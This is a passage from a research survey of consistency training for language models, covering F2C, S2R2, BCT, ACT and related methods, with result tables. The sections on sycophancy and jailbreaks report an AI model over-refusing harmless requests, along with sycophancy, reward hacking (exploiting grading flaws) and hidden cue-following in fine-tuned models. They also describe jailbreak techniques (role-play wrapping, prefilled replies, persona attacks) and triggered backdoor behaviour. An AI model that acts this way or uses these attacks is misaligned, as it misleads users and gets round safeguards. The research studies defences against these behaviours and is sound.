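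Results on open-ended requests are also discouraging. Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024), who introduced RobustAlpacaEval in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, found that swarm distillation made performance more consistent but lowered it overall. A voting-based method did make performance more stable.

### Flip-Flop Consistency

Flip-Flop Consistency, or F2C, replaces the average with a vote. Hejabi and colleagues record which label the model gives the highest probability under each template. If more than half of the templates produce the same label, that label becomes the pseudo-label, which takes the place of a correct answer in training. In the example with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.05, the pseudo-label would be "yes".

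F2C also measures the confidence of each majority vote by its margin, which is the log-probability of the majority label minus that of the best alternative, each averaged over the label's tokens. For one-token labels, a margin of 1.5 means that the majority label is about 4.5 times as probable as the best alternative. The table shows how F2C treats a question with five phrasings and three possible labels, A, B and C, when the confidence threshold is 1.5 and at most two phrasings can set the target.

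| Labels under the five phrasings | Margins of the majority votes | What training does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A, A, B, B, C | No majority | Skips the question |
| A, A, A, A, A | 2.1, 1.9, 1.6, 1.5, 1.2 | Makes A more probable under all five and draws the five distributions together |
| A, A, A, A, B | 2.0, 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 | Makes A more probable under all five and pulls the last three phrasings toward the average of the first two |

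In the second row, the vote is unanimous and the median margin, 1.6, is above the threshold, so F2C treats all five phrasings as equally reliable. If the median had been 0.8, only the two most confident phrasings would have set the target, as in the third row. The phrasings that F2C pulls toward the target in that row include two that already voted for A, because their margins are small. The pull gets stronger as the gap in confidence between the two groups grows. The two phrasings that set the target also move toward each other.

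Hejabi and colleagues presented F2C in July 2026 at ACL, a leading conference on language processing. They tested it on the same 11 datasets that Zhou and colleagues used, with 4 to 15 templates per dataset. These are the averages for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Agreement is the share of template pairs that produce the same label.

| Training | Agreement | Mean F1 | Standard deviation of F1 across templates |
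| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 66.9% | 47.5 | 10.0 |
| Swarm distillation | 66.5% | 48.9 | 9.6 |
| Majority-vote loss alone | 78.5% | 55.9 | 7.0 |
| F2C | 78.5% | 56.5 | 6.7 |

F2C raised agreement by an average of 11.6 points and F1 by 8.9. The majority-vote loss alone raised agreement by 11.7 and F1 by 8.4, so nearly all of the benefit comes from the vote. The alignment terms, with their margins and targets, add about 0.6 points of F1. They had larger effects on some individual datasets, raising agreement by 4.6 points on HellaSwag but lowering it by 2.9 and 3.7 on two of the three ANLI sets.

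Part of the problem may be that templates use different answer words. One template for judging a review might use "Positive" and another "Good". F2C's alignment terms compare probabilities over the whole vocabulary, which should differ between the two templates even when the model gives the same verdict. Making those probabilities more similar would then conflict with the majority-vote loss.

F2C avoids labels only in its losses. Hejabi and colleagues used correct answers on a validation set to decide which version of the model to keep, and chose F2C's seven settings separately for each dataset. This protects F2C from the kind of failure Zhou and colleagues had on WSC, but a developer with no labeled data couldn't do the same.

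A second model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, gave similar results. F2C raised agreement by 14.2 points and F1 by 8.0.

### Other datasets and new templates

Hejabi and colleagues trained Qwen on one dataset at a time and tested it on the ten others to see whether the effect transfers. F1 rose in 74 of the 80 pairs of training and test datasets, and agreement rose in 64. The average gains were 7.6 points of F1 and 7.5 points of agreement. These averages somewhat overstate the effect, because the researchers did not train on three datasets where F2C had done badly.

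Training on a different dataset helped almost as much as training on the one used for testing. COPA has only 300 training examples, all about cause and effect, yet training on it raised F1 on other datasets by an average of 11.8 points. The model can't have learned much about pronouns or word meanings from COPA, so it more likely learned something general about picking an option under a template. The HellaSwag results also suggest this. The majority labels used for training had an F1 of only 37.8, but the trained model reached 70.3. One explanation is that the errors in those labels followed no pattern the model could learn, while the correct labels did.

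To test the model on new templates, Hejabi and colleagues reserved five of the 15 ANLI templates and trained on five or ten of the others. On RTE, they trained on five templates and tested on the other five. F1 and agreement on the reserved templates improved over the untrained model. Training on more templates generally helped, although ten did slightly worse than five on the hardest ANLI set. The paper also reports a gain on that set from training on 15 templates, but those include the reserved ones.

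F2C also changed hidden states, although it never compares them. Just before the answer begins, where CoIN's effect mostly disappears, states for different templates became more similar on ten of the 11 datasets. On RTE, for example, the similarity rose from 0.947 to 0.988. States for RTE inputs with different correct labels also moved slightly further apart, so the model had not started treating every input alike.

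### When the majority is wrong

The three datasets on which F2C failed with Qwen are CB (inference between sentences), WSC (pronouns) and WiC (word meanings).

| Dataset | F1 of the majority labels | Agreement, before and after F2C | Mean F1, before and after F2C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CB | 35.8 | 46.7% → 50.3% | 31.7 → 31.8 |
| WSC | 38.7 | 74.3% → 75.2% | 42.4 → 41.7 |
| WiC | 1.2 | 85.0% → 87.0% | 11.5 → 10.0 |

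Agreement rose on all three datasets, but F1 stayed flat or fell. The majority labels were often wrong, so F2C trained the model to repeat its mistakes more consistently. The changes on CB and WSC are small, and those test sets have only 56 and 95 examples, but the effect on WiC is clear. Qwen tends to answer "no" on WiC with most of the ten templates, so a vote among them can't correct that tendency.

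Skipping questions without a majority answer does not solve this, because a shared error can produce a majority as easily as a correct answer can. On WiC, almost every question had a majority answer. Requiring a larger majority would not have helped much either.

The method depends heavily on the model's starting point because voting amplifies whichever tendency the model already has. Suppose five phrasings of a yes-or-no question each lead to the right answer with probability 0.6, independently of one another. The majority is then right 68% of the time. If the probability is 0.4, the majority is right only 32% of the time. Real phrasings are far from independent, since the same model answers all of them, so a vote of five carries less information than this calculation assumes.

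When the majority answer is wrong, training a model to match it harms users. If a model gets a question right under two phrasings out of five, some users get the right answer, and anyone who asks twice may notice the inconsistency. After training makes all five phrasings produce the majority answer, nobody gets the right answer and there is no inconsistency to notice. Anyone training on a majority vote therefore needs at least a small labeled sample to check whether the majority can be trusted. That check has to be repeated for each model, since F2C raised Llama's F1 on WSC from 44.7 to 54.6, while Qwen failed on the same task.

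### Consistency within longer texts

F2C needs a fixed list of labels to vote on, and a single divergence over a long output can miss an important change. A summary may keep almost all of its wording after a small change to the prompt but report a different number or reach a different conclusion. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?*, therefore compare summaries piece by piece. They alter the article that the model has to summarize, by adding typing errors, deleting words, substituting synonyms or paraphrasing. Their method, S2R2, works as follows:

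1. The model processes the reference summary twice, once after the original article and once after the altered one.
2. A program splits the summary into segments at punctuation marks and averages the hidden states within each segment.
3. It matches the segments from the two runs by optimal transport, a technique that finds the cheapest overall pairing. The cost of a pair is 1 minus the cosine similarity of its hidden states.
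4. The loss penalizes both the average change and the largest changes.

S2R2 thus compares hidden states that belong to the output, not output probabilities. Because both runs use the same reference summary, the segments already correspond one to one, and the matching step probably makes little difference in training. The distinctive part is the loss. If d₁ to d_U are the changes in the U segments and d̄ is their average, it is

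$$L_{\mathrm{segment}} = \bar{d} + \frac{\ln\left(e^{\beta d_1} + \dots + e^{\beta d_U}\right)}{\beta}$$

The second term is a smooth version of the maximum, and β controls how strongly the largest change dominates. For example, two four-segment summaries can both have an average change of 0.14, one because every segment changes by 0.14 and the other because three segments change by 0.02 and one by 0.50. With β at 10, the second term is 0.28 for the first summary and 0.50 for the second. Training therefore puts the most weight on the segment that changed most. Another term keeps the LoRA matrices small to stop fine-tuning from amplifying the effect of an altered input.

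Li and colleagues compare S2R2 with R3F and SMART, two older methods that keep a model's output distribution stable when its input changes slightly. The table shows how much the meaning of a generated summary changed when the article was paraphrased, measured as 1 minus an embedding-based similarity score, so lower is better.

| Model and dataset | R3F | SMART | S2R2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BART-base, CNN/DailyMail (news) | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
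| BART-base, XSum (news) | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| T5-base, PubMed (medical papers) | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.29 |
| Mistral-7B, PubMed | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.84 |

S2R2 was best in two of the four settings, and by a wide margin in only one. With Mistral-7B, the largest model, SMART did clearly better. The paper also reports that S2R2 reduced the loss in ROUGE-L on CNN/DailyMail by 81% compared with SMART, but that figure seems to depend on gains and losses cancelling out in the average. Taken at face value, the three printed changes average 0.26% for S2R2 and 0.65% for SMART, a reduction of 60%, and both averages are too small to matter to a reader.

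S2R2's advantage is clearer on unfamiliar datasets. When BART-base was trained on CNN/DailyMail and tested on medical papers, the meaning of its summaries changed by an average of 0.19 across all alterations with S2R2, 0.33 with SMART and 0.63 with R3F. When it was trained on XSum and tested on CNN/DailyMail, the averages were 0.27, 0.35 and 0.67.

None of these measures shows whether the summaries were good. The results tables give only the changes between the original and the altered article, so a model that writes vague summaries could look very stable. Li and colleagues also have not yet tested the segment loss and the limit on LoRA growth separately. Smaller adapters alone might account for some of the stability, since a model that changes less from its pretrained state has less opportunity to learn patterns specific to one dataset.

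## Training models to ignore irrelevant framing

Besides rewording a request, users can add something to it that should make no difference, such as their own opinion of the answer or a fictional role for the model to play. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to go along with a user's beliefs even when they are wrong. A *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets a model to fulfil a harmful request it would normally refuse, for example by presenting it as role-play. In both cases, the model often responds well without the addition. Developers therefore have some reason to trust the response to one version of the prompt, which isn't the case with paraphrases.

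### Training on the clean response

*Bias-augmented consistency training* (BCT) uses that response as the target. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, introduced the method, which has three steps:

1. The model responds to a clean prompt, such as "What is 2 + 2?"
2. A program adds a cue to the prompt, as in "I think the answer is 5. What is 2 + 2?"
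3. SFT trains the model to give its clean response to the altered prompt.

If x is the clean prompt, x̃ the altered one and y the response that the original model gave to x, the loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{BCT}} = -\sum_t \log P(y_t \mid \tilde{x}, y_{<t})$$

This is the ordinary SFT loss, except that the target comes from the model and nobody has to check whether it is correct.

Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on 10,000 such examples, half of them with step-by-step reasoning, and mixed in 10,000 ordinary instructions. In every example, the cue was a user suggesting an answer. The program picked this answer at random, so it was sometimes right. They also trained a control model on its own clean responses to clean prompts. The table shows how much more often each model chose a particular wrong answer when the prompt pointed to it. For the "Are you sure?" and option-order tests, it shows how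 often the model changed its answer. The test questions came from datasets not used in training.

| Cue | GPT-3.5 | Control | BCT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| User suggests an answer (used in training) | 23% | 16% | 3% |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50% | 39% | 17% |
| An earlier example has a wrong label | 36% | 28% | 10% |
| A black square marks an option | 52% | 34% | 21% |
| Prompt contains an argument for a wrong answer | 67% | 72% | 59% |
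| Two options swap places | 51% | 48% | 49% |

BCT removed 86% of the effect of the trained cue. Across eight kinds of cue not used in training, the average effect fell from 43% to 27%, compared with 38% for the control. Varying the wording of the training cue helped considerably. Chua and colleagues used 64 paraphrases of the user's suggestion, written by GPT-4. When they trained with a single wording instead, the reduction on the other cues shrank from 37% to 20%.

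Learning to ignore cues did not make the model less sensitive to paraphrasing. Chua and colleagues gave the models ten paraphrases of each of 600 questions and measured the entropy of the answers, which is 1 bit if they split evenly between two options. Entropy was 1.01 bits for GPT-3.5 and 1.10 for both the BCT and control models. GPT-4 had an entropy of 0.76, so there was room for improvement. Chua and colleagues suggest that BCT failed to reduce the effect of option order because the prompt contains no extra text to ignore. A paraphrased prompt doesn't either, so this seems the most likely explanation here too.

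### Matching hidden states instead

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compare BCT with a method of their own, *activation consistency training* (ACT). Instead of training on a response, ACT makes the hidden states for the altered prompt resemble those for the clean one:

$$L_{\mathrm{ACT}} = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{(l,t) \in S} \left\| h_{l,t}(\tilde{x}) - h^{0}_{l,t}(x) \right\|^2$$

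Here h is the hidden state at layer l and token t, and h⁰ is the corresponding state in the original model. S covers all layers, but only the tokens at the end of the prompt that both versions share. In the arithmetic example, those are the tokens of "What is 2 + 2?" Their states can carry information about the user's suggestion, which comes before them, and ACT trains the model to remove that information. Because the targets stay fixed throughout training, giving every prompt the same state would raise the loss, so ACT does not need the negative examples that contrastive training requires.

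Before training, Irpan and colleagues tested whether matching states would help. They copied the clean states into Gemma 2 2B, a small open Google model, while it processed prompts in which a user suggested a wrong answer to an MMLU question. The model avoided the suggested answer 86% of the time, up from 49%. This is about the best it could do, since it gets 39% of MMLU questions wrong without any suggestion. If those errors are spread evenly across the three wrong options, it would choose the suggested one 13% of the time by chance. When the states were copied at only one layer, the model avoided the suggested answer 65% of the time.

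### Sycophancy and jailbreaks

Training achieved less than copying. The table shows how often five models avoided the suggested wrong answer. The last column estimates how each model would score if it ignored suggestions completely, using the calculation above with the model's MMLU accuracy before training.

| Model | Before | BCT | ACT | If the suggestion had no effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
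| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% | 87% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% | 92% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% | 89% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% | 97% |

On this estimate, BCT removed 30 to 45% of the suggestion's effect, much less than the 86% that Chua and colleagues got with GPT-3.5. ACT did about as well or slightly better on the Gemma models. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the strongest of the five, ACT's gain of 0.7 points was within the margin of error, and accuracy on the unaltered questions fell by 2.5 points.

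For jailbreaks, Irpan and colleagues wrapped harmful requests in role-play, added prefixes and suffixes, or hid them in long lists of harmless requests. They kept only the cases in which the model refused the plain request but answered the wrapped one, between 830 and 1,330 per model. ClearHarm and WildguardTest measure how many attacks succeed. XSTest and WildJailbreak contain harmless requests that look dangerous, and measure how many the model still answers. These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash:

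| Training | ClearHarm, attacks that succeed | WildguardTest, attacks that succeed | XSTest, harmless requests answered | WildJailbreak, harmless requests answered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| BCT | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |
| ACT | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |
| SFT on an older model's responses | 11.2% | 13.9% | 82.6% | 87.5% |

BCT stopped nearly all the attacks, but the model also began to refuse about a quarter of the harmless requests in WildJailbreak. Some of this was to be expected because every training example ended in a refusal. Irpan and colleagues think mixing in harmless requests would correct it. ACT stopped far fewer attacks but had little effect on whether models answered harmless requests. Both Gemma 3 models answered at least as many of them after ACT as before, while Gemini answered seven fewer of 86 XSTest prompts.

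ACT may defend less well partly because its loss applies only to the ending that the two prompts share. If a jailbreak adds text after the request, the prompts share almost no ending, so the loss covers very few tokens. Using both methods together gave about the same results as BCT alone.

### Why the model supplies its own targets

Developers usually train against sycophancy and jailbreaks with a fixed set of example responses, which can go out of date. If a company changes its guidelines, say to make refusals less apologetic, the old examples keep teaching the old style. BCT takes its targets from the model's own responses to clean prompts, so when the developer changes those responses, the next round of targets changes too. Irpan and colleagues didn't test this, but it follows from how the method works.

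Training on old examples from a weaker model may also make a newer model less capable, though the evidence is mixed. When Gemini 2.5 Flash was trained against sycophancy on responses from GPT-3.5, a model roughly two years older, its MMLU accuracy fell from 90.3% to 66.4%, while BCT lowered it by about one point. In the jailbreak experiment, the old responses came from Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was only one generation behind. Compared with BCT, training on these responses let more attacks succeed but also led the model to answer more harmless requests. Fresh responses probably matter most when the alternative is to use responses from a much older model.

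### Other parts of the model and other threats

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to two more places inside the model. *Attention consistency training* (AttCT) uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence to make attention weights, which determine how strongly each token draws on earlier ones, similar for the clean and the altered prompt. MLPCT uses cosine similarity to align the internal states of the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. In sycophancy tests, averaged over five open models, 2% of the cue's effect remained after AttCT and 19% after MLPCT. Both methods reduced the effect much more than BCT did.

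They also tried all four methods on new kinds of altered prompt:

- **Borrowed personas.** A list of harmless biographical facts about a figure such as Hitler can lead a model to answer as that person. After training on Hitler alone, BCT and MLPCT stopped this for all 44 personas in the test, though MLPCT also made responses worse when the persona was benign.
- **Prefilled responses.** An attacker writes the first words of the model's reply, such as "Yes, absolutely". BCT eliminated the effect of these attacks. The other three methods had almost nothing to train on, most likely because the added words come after the prompt and can't change the model's states for it.
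- **Repeated rejection.** When a user turns down every answer, Gemma models start to write replies that read as distressed. BCT nearly eliminated such replies, and the three internal methods made them more common.

A fourth test used models that developers had fine-tuned on harmful examples under a special system prompt, so that the bad behavior would appear only with that prompt. Restoring the prompt brings the behavior back, but BCT reduced it to nearly zero in this case too.

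Training against one threat can make another worse. After BCT against distress, Gemma 3 27B stayed calm and kept engaging with the user, but its jailbreak success rate on ClearHarm rose from 49% to 87%. BCT against jailbreaks cut the same model's sycophancy by more than half but left that rate at 51%, which is hard to reconcile with the near-total defense that Irpan and colleagues report for Gemini.

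### When the clean response is at fault

All of these methods use the model's behavior on the clean prompt as the standard, so any faults in that behavior spread to the other prompts, just as training on a majority vote spreads the majority answer even when it is wrong. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that a model could become consistently unsafe, so they kept only requests that the model refused when asked plainly.

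Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested consistency training on models that already behaved badly. They built 108 models with known faults by fine-tuning open models on bad examples, then applied seven kinds of consistency training. For BCT and ACT, the table gives the change in how often the fault appeared, averaged over 20 runs each.

| Fault | BCT | ACT |
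| --- | --- | --- |
| Exploiting flaws in how a task is graded | −48.5 points | −55.2 points |
| Broad misbehavior learned from narrow harmful examples | −17.5 points | −17.2 points |
| Reliance on a misleading pattern in the data | −13.2 points | +9.5 points |
| Sycophancy | +10.0 points | +18.8 points |

Sycophancy got worse in 18 of the 20 ACT runs and 13 of the 20 BCT runs, though the BCT result could be chance. Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training suppresses faults that vary from prompt to prompt and strengthens those that always take the same form. Sycophantic replies in their models followed a rigid template of validation and praise, while the attempts to exploit grading differed widely.

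They say their results differ from those of Irpan and colleagues because their own models were often sycophantic from the start, even on clean prompts. This doesn't quite fit their printed example, in which the clean prompt asks for the greatest common divisor of two numbers and offers no opinion to agree with. The models may have added praise anyway, by default. The problem nearly vanished in models that had already learned to follow instructions, which is the more relevant finding for most developers. Across methods, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in the base versions of Llama 3.1 and fell by 0.2 points in the instruction-tuned versions.

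### When the cue is right

Training a model to copy whole responses may also teach it to follow a cue without mentioning it in its stated reasoning. To avoid this, *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (Imran, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) instead uses reinforcement learning to make the model choose the suggested answer equally often with and without the cue, and does not constrain the rest of the response.

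Users are sometimes right, and a model trained by any of these methods to disregard their suggestions will disregard the good ones too. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, trained Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B with BCT, ACT, AttCT and rate matching on the same questions. They then took questions that the models got wrong on their own and added a suggestion of either the correct answer or another wrong one. Before training, the models followed both kinds of suggestion more than half the time. After training, they followed both far less often, and the two drops were nearly equal for every method.

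The training data explain much of this. The suggestion was wrong in 80% of the questions, and BCT's target was always the model's answer without the suggestion, even when the suggestion was right. For Gemma, that target contradicted a correct suggestion in 144 of 239 cases, so BCT was training the model to reject the right answer in those cases. Using the correct labels to choose better targets preserved more of the model's tendency to follow correct suggestions, but the model also resisted wrong ones less.

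The protection also depended on where the suggestion appeared. All training prompts put it before the question. When Gupta and colleagues compared suggestions that had been about equally persuasive before training, ACT reduced Llama's following of wrong suggestions by 82% if the suggestion came before the answer options and by 17% if it came after them. Varying the position during training made BCT more effective against suggestions at the end of the prompt, but on Llama it halved the benefit for suggestions at the start. These are small models that answered with a single letter, and a model that reasons first might weigh a suggestion better.

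When developers build the training pairs, they assume that certain cues are irrelevant. This assumption is safe for a black square next to an option, but much less safe for a user's opinion, because a physician's suspicion of a particular diagnosis is evidence. Some tasks also require the model to follow the user. When Chua and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on instructions to repeat a user's mistake, accuracy fell from 52.4% to 45.0% after BCT.

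### Consistency as a general aim

In a blog post about their experiments, Irpan, Turner and colleagues recommend BCT and suggest that alignment may sometimes be less about saying exactly the right thing than about saying the same thing across situations. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, go further and propose self-consistency as a general aim of training. Ordinary training scores each response separately. A reply that endorses a user's view can look reasonable by itself, and the sycophancy shows only when another user with the opposite view gets an endorsement too. They would therefore add a score for groups of responses:

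$$\max_\theta \; J(\theta) + \lambda \, \mathbb{E}\left[\phi(x_1, \dots, x_n, y_1, \dots, y_n)\right]$$

J is an ordinary training objective to be maximized, and λ sets the weight of consistency. φ is 0 if the responses y₁ to yₙ are consistent with each other and −1 if they aren't.

Consistent responses can differ. For two contradictory statements, φ can require the model to call one true and the other false. A model that ignored the difference between them would fail, so a broad enough set of such constraints would guard against some of the indifference that Gupta and colleagues found. Someone still has to decide which relation should hold between which prompts. Pres and colleagues argue that this is easier than writing good responses, and that language models can do much of the judging. That seems right for paraphrases, but a user's opinion is harder to judge because how much it should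 count depends on who holds it and why.

Pres and colleagues accept that a model could satisfy φ with evasive answers that never contradict one another, so they want to keep the ordinary objective or a penalty for drifting from the original model. They don't think models should be perfectly consistent, and they leave open when consistency becomes harmful rigidity. With these qualifications, their proposal is compatible with the results of Africa and Mani, who advise developers to correct faults such as sycophancy before consistency training and to repeat their safety tests afterward.

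## Controlled comparison of the methods on unseen tasks

The studies of paraphrase training described so far used different models, data and measures, so their results can't show which method works best. Many also tested models on tasks they had been trained on. In September 2026, Sadrieh and Štefánik published a comparison in which they trained the same models on the same data with each method, then tested them on kinds of task absent from the training data.

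The comparison used two small models, Qwen3-0.6B and Llama3.2-1B, and two larger ones, Qwen3-8B and Llama3.1-8B. All four were base versions, without instruction tuning. The small models were fully fine-tuned, and the 8B models were trained with LoRA. The 48 training datasets cover question answering, summarization, sentiment, topic classification and paraphrase recognition, with up to 10,240 examples each. The 11 test datasets cover inference between sentences, word meanings, pronouns and commonsense choices.

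The templates are human-written and come from PromptSource. Sadrieh and Štefánik checked them by hand and removed those that no longer worked or changed the task, which left 5 to 15 per test dataset. The remaining templates differ in structure as well as wording. On COPA, the test of cause and effect, one template gives the options and then adds "We are looking for a cause", while another opens with "Exercise: choose the most plausible alternative."

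Sadrieh and Štefánik scored the models' written answers with ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with the reference answers. For each test dataset, they recorded the average score over all templates, the best template's score and the worst template's score. They then averaged each of these over the 11 datasets.

### Four ways to arrange the templates

During fine-tuning, a model processes a batch of examples and then adjusts its weights once. A developer with several templates per dataset has to decide which of them go into the same batch. Suppose that a dataset has six templates and that a batch holds 24 prompts. The comparison includes four arrangements:

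| Arrangement | What a batch contains |
| --- | --- |
| One template only | 24 different inputs, always in the same template |
| All shuffled | A random mix of inputs and templates |
| One template per batch | 24 different inputs in one template, with other templates in other batches |
| All templates in one batch | Four different inputs, each in all six templates |

The baseline is ordinary instruction tuning, which uses only one template. The other three arrangements all train on the same prompts and answers and differ only in the order. Using one template per batch resembles PAFT, in which Wei and colleagues use the same prompt for several steps before switching.

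Sadrieh and Štefánik also reproduced PPCL, which penalizes differences between the output distributions for two phrasings, and CoIN, which adds a contrastive loss on hidden states. Both methods need templates that share the same expected answer, so each dataset contributes only its largest group of templates with matching answers. Excluding datasets with fewer than three such templates leaves 38 of the 48. The comparison includes a shuffled run on the same reduced set to show how much this restriction matters.

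### Results on the small models

Each cell gives the ROUGE-L score averaged over all templates, followed by the score with the worst template.

| Training | Qwen3-0.6B | Llama3.2-1B | Qwen3-8B | Llama3.1-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One template only | 0.514 / 0.308 | 0.479 / 0.210 | 0.634 / 0.416 | 0.639 / 0.519 |
| All shuffled | 0.554 / 0.406 | 0.531 / 0.310 | 0.668 / 0.485 | 0.642 / 0.458 |
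| All shuffled, matching answers only | 0.549 / 0.416 | 0.531 / 0.311 | 0.663 / 0.477 | 0.634 / 0.473 |
| One template per batch | 0.563 / 0.449 | 0.534 / 0.363 | 0.653 / 0.462 | 0.645 / 0.493 |
| All templates in one batch | 0.556 / 0.452 | 0.524 / 0.379 | 0.655 / 0.467 | 0.648 / 0.464 |
| PPCL | 0.521 / 0.368 | 0.531 / 0.316 | 0.659 / 0.480 | 0.649 / 0.470 |
| CoIN | 0.529 / 0.392 | 0.511 / 0.302 | 0.673 / 0.480 | 0.643 / 0.530 |

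Using several templates improved the small models' worst-template scores more than their average scores. With one template per batch, the worst-template score rose from 0.210 to 0.363 for Llama3.2-1B and from 0.308 to 0.449 for Qwen3-0.6B, while each model's average rose by about 0.05.

Some of this gain comes from longer training, since a run with several templates takes several times as many steps. When Sadrieh and Štefánik trained on a single template for five epochs instead of one, the worst-template score reached 0.242 on Llama3.2-1B and 0.354 on Qwen3-0.6B. So the extra steps alone produced about a fifth of the gain on Llama and about a third on Qwen.

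Sadrieh and Štefánik prefer one template per batch. They say that putting all templates in one batch narrows the gap between the best and worst templates mainly by lowering the best scores. Their table only partly supports this. On both small models, putting all templates in one batch lowered the best-template score, from 0.634 to 0.608 on Llama3.2-1B and from 0.648 to 0.627 on Qwen3-0.6B, but it also gave the highest worst-template score of any method, by a small margin. A developer who cares most about the worst case might accept the lower best score.

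PPCL and CoIN helped the small models little or not at all beyond training on varied templates. On Qwen3-0.6B, both did worse than shuffling the same set of templates. On Llama3.2-1B, PPCL matched the shuffled run and CoIN did worse. This fits the original PPCL results, in which most of the recovery came from training on altered requests with correct labels rather than from the divergence term.

Wording still mattered a great deal after every kind of training. Sadrieh and Štefánik report that the remaining gap between the best and worst template was 40 to 57% of performance, with the 57% gap coming from training on only one template. Averaged over the four models, every method that uses several templates left a gap of about 40 to 47% of the average score.

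### Exceptions among the 8B models

Llama3.1-8B gained almost nothing from additional templates. Its average scores all lie between 0.634 and 0.649. Its worst-template score was 0.519 after training on one template. Most methods that used several templates lowered that score, and only CoIN raised it, to 0.530. Sadrieh and Štefánik suggest that the model already performed too well to gain much more. Nearly all of its improvement came in the first 1,000 steps, when it learned to produce answers in the required format.

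Using one template per batch also made this model's progress erratic. On new examples from the training datasets, its score was 64.3 out of 100 after 4,000 steps and 56.5 after 5,000, and it kept rising and falling without a trend. The result therefore depends partly on when training stops.

When Llama3.1-8B only had to rank the answer options, PPCL had the highest average accuracy, at 58.7%, compared with 56.4% for all shuffled and 54.5% for one template only.

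On Qwen3-8B, CoIN had the highest average of any method (0.673), closely followed by all shuffled (0.668). This model also needed fine-tuning least. With four solved examples in the prompt and no fine-tuning, it scored 0.660 on average and 0.469 with the worst template, about the same as several of the fine-tuned versions. The examples came from the test task, which gave this approach an advantage. Llama3.2-1B averaged only 0.192 with the same approach.

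The reduced template set also makes PPCL and CoIN look slightly worse than they are. CoIN had a higher average and a higher worst-template score than the shuffled run on the same templates on both 8B models. The evidence against the additional losses is therefore stronger for the small models than for the large ones, although most of these differences are small.

### Why PPCL and CoIN failed to transfer

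An additional loss can fail because training with it doesn't produce the intended change, or because that change doesn't help. Sadrieh and Štefánik measured the quantities that CoIN and PPCL are meant to change.

To examine CoIN, the researchers measured separation, which is the similarity between hidden states for the same example in different templates minus the similarity between different examples. A high value means that the states reflect content more than wording. At the last token of the answer, where CoIN applies its loss, its separation was 0.74 to 0.79, while no other method exceeded 0.063. At the last token of the prompt, where the model starts to write its reply, CoIN led by at most 0.03 on the Qwen models. On Llama3.2-1B, its separation there was 0.21, lower than the 0.26 for the method that uses one template per batch.

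Sadrieh also tried applying the contrastive loss at the end of the prompt instead, using the two small models in the thesis. The separation at that position rose to 0.61 on both, but ROUGE-L fell by 0.4 points on Llama3.2-1B and by 4.4 on Qwen3-0.6B, and the answers to individual questions varied as much as before or slightly more. Across the methods in the thesis, greater separation at the prompt tends to go with higher scores (an average rank correlation of 0.38), but increasing it directly didn't raise them. The contrastive loss only requires paraphrases to be closer to each other than to other examples, so this experiment doesn't rule out a benefit from making the hidden states of paraphrases nearly equal.

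PPCL had a different problem. The table shows the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's predictions for the first token of the answer under different templates. Lower values mean closer agreement. The familiar tasks use new inputs in templates from the training data.

| Training | Llama3.2-1B, familiar | Llama3.2-1B, unseen | Qwen3-0.6B, familiar | Qwen3-0.6B, unseen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
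| One template only | 0.109 | 0.070 | 0.126 | 0.096 |
| All shuffled | 0.032 | 0.084 | 0.031 | 0.095 |
| One template per batch | 0.033 | 0.080 | 0.032 | 0.077 |
| PPCL | 0.024 | 0.088 | 0.036 | 0.102 |

On familiar tasks, training on varied templates cut the divergence by more than two-thirds, which left PPCL little to improve. PPCL reduced it slightly more on Llama3.2-1B but not on Qwen3-0.6B. On unseen tasks, PPCL's predictions agreed less than those of a model trained on one template. The original PPCL experiments covered only tasks from training, so they couldn't have revealed this.

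### Conflicting gradients

Training adjusts each weight according to its gradient, which measures how the loss would change if the weight increased slightly. When a batch contains several templates, the program averages their gradients, so gradients with opposite signs partly cancel. If one template gives a gradient of 0.5 for a weight and another gives −0.2, the average is 0.15.

To see how often this happens, Sadrieh and Štefánik computed a separate gradient for each template while training the two Llama models with all templates in one batch. At least two templates had gradients with opposite signs on 57% of the trainable parameters of Llama3.2-1B and 64% of those of Llama3.1-8B. Averaging reduced the length of the gradient by 18 to 20%. The conflict was greatest in the earliest layers. In the attention layers of Llama3.1-8B, the share of parameters with conflicting gradients fell from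 81% in the first block to 57% in the last, perhaps because later layers depend less on the exact wording.

These percentages make the conflict sound worse than it is, because a weight counts as conflicting even if only one template pushes it in the opposite direction from the rest. If five templates each had an independent 85% chance of pushing a weight in the common direction, about 56% of the weights would count as conflicting. The average cosine similarity between two templates' gradients was about 0.54, so the gradients mostly pointed in a similar overall direction.

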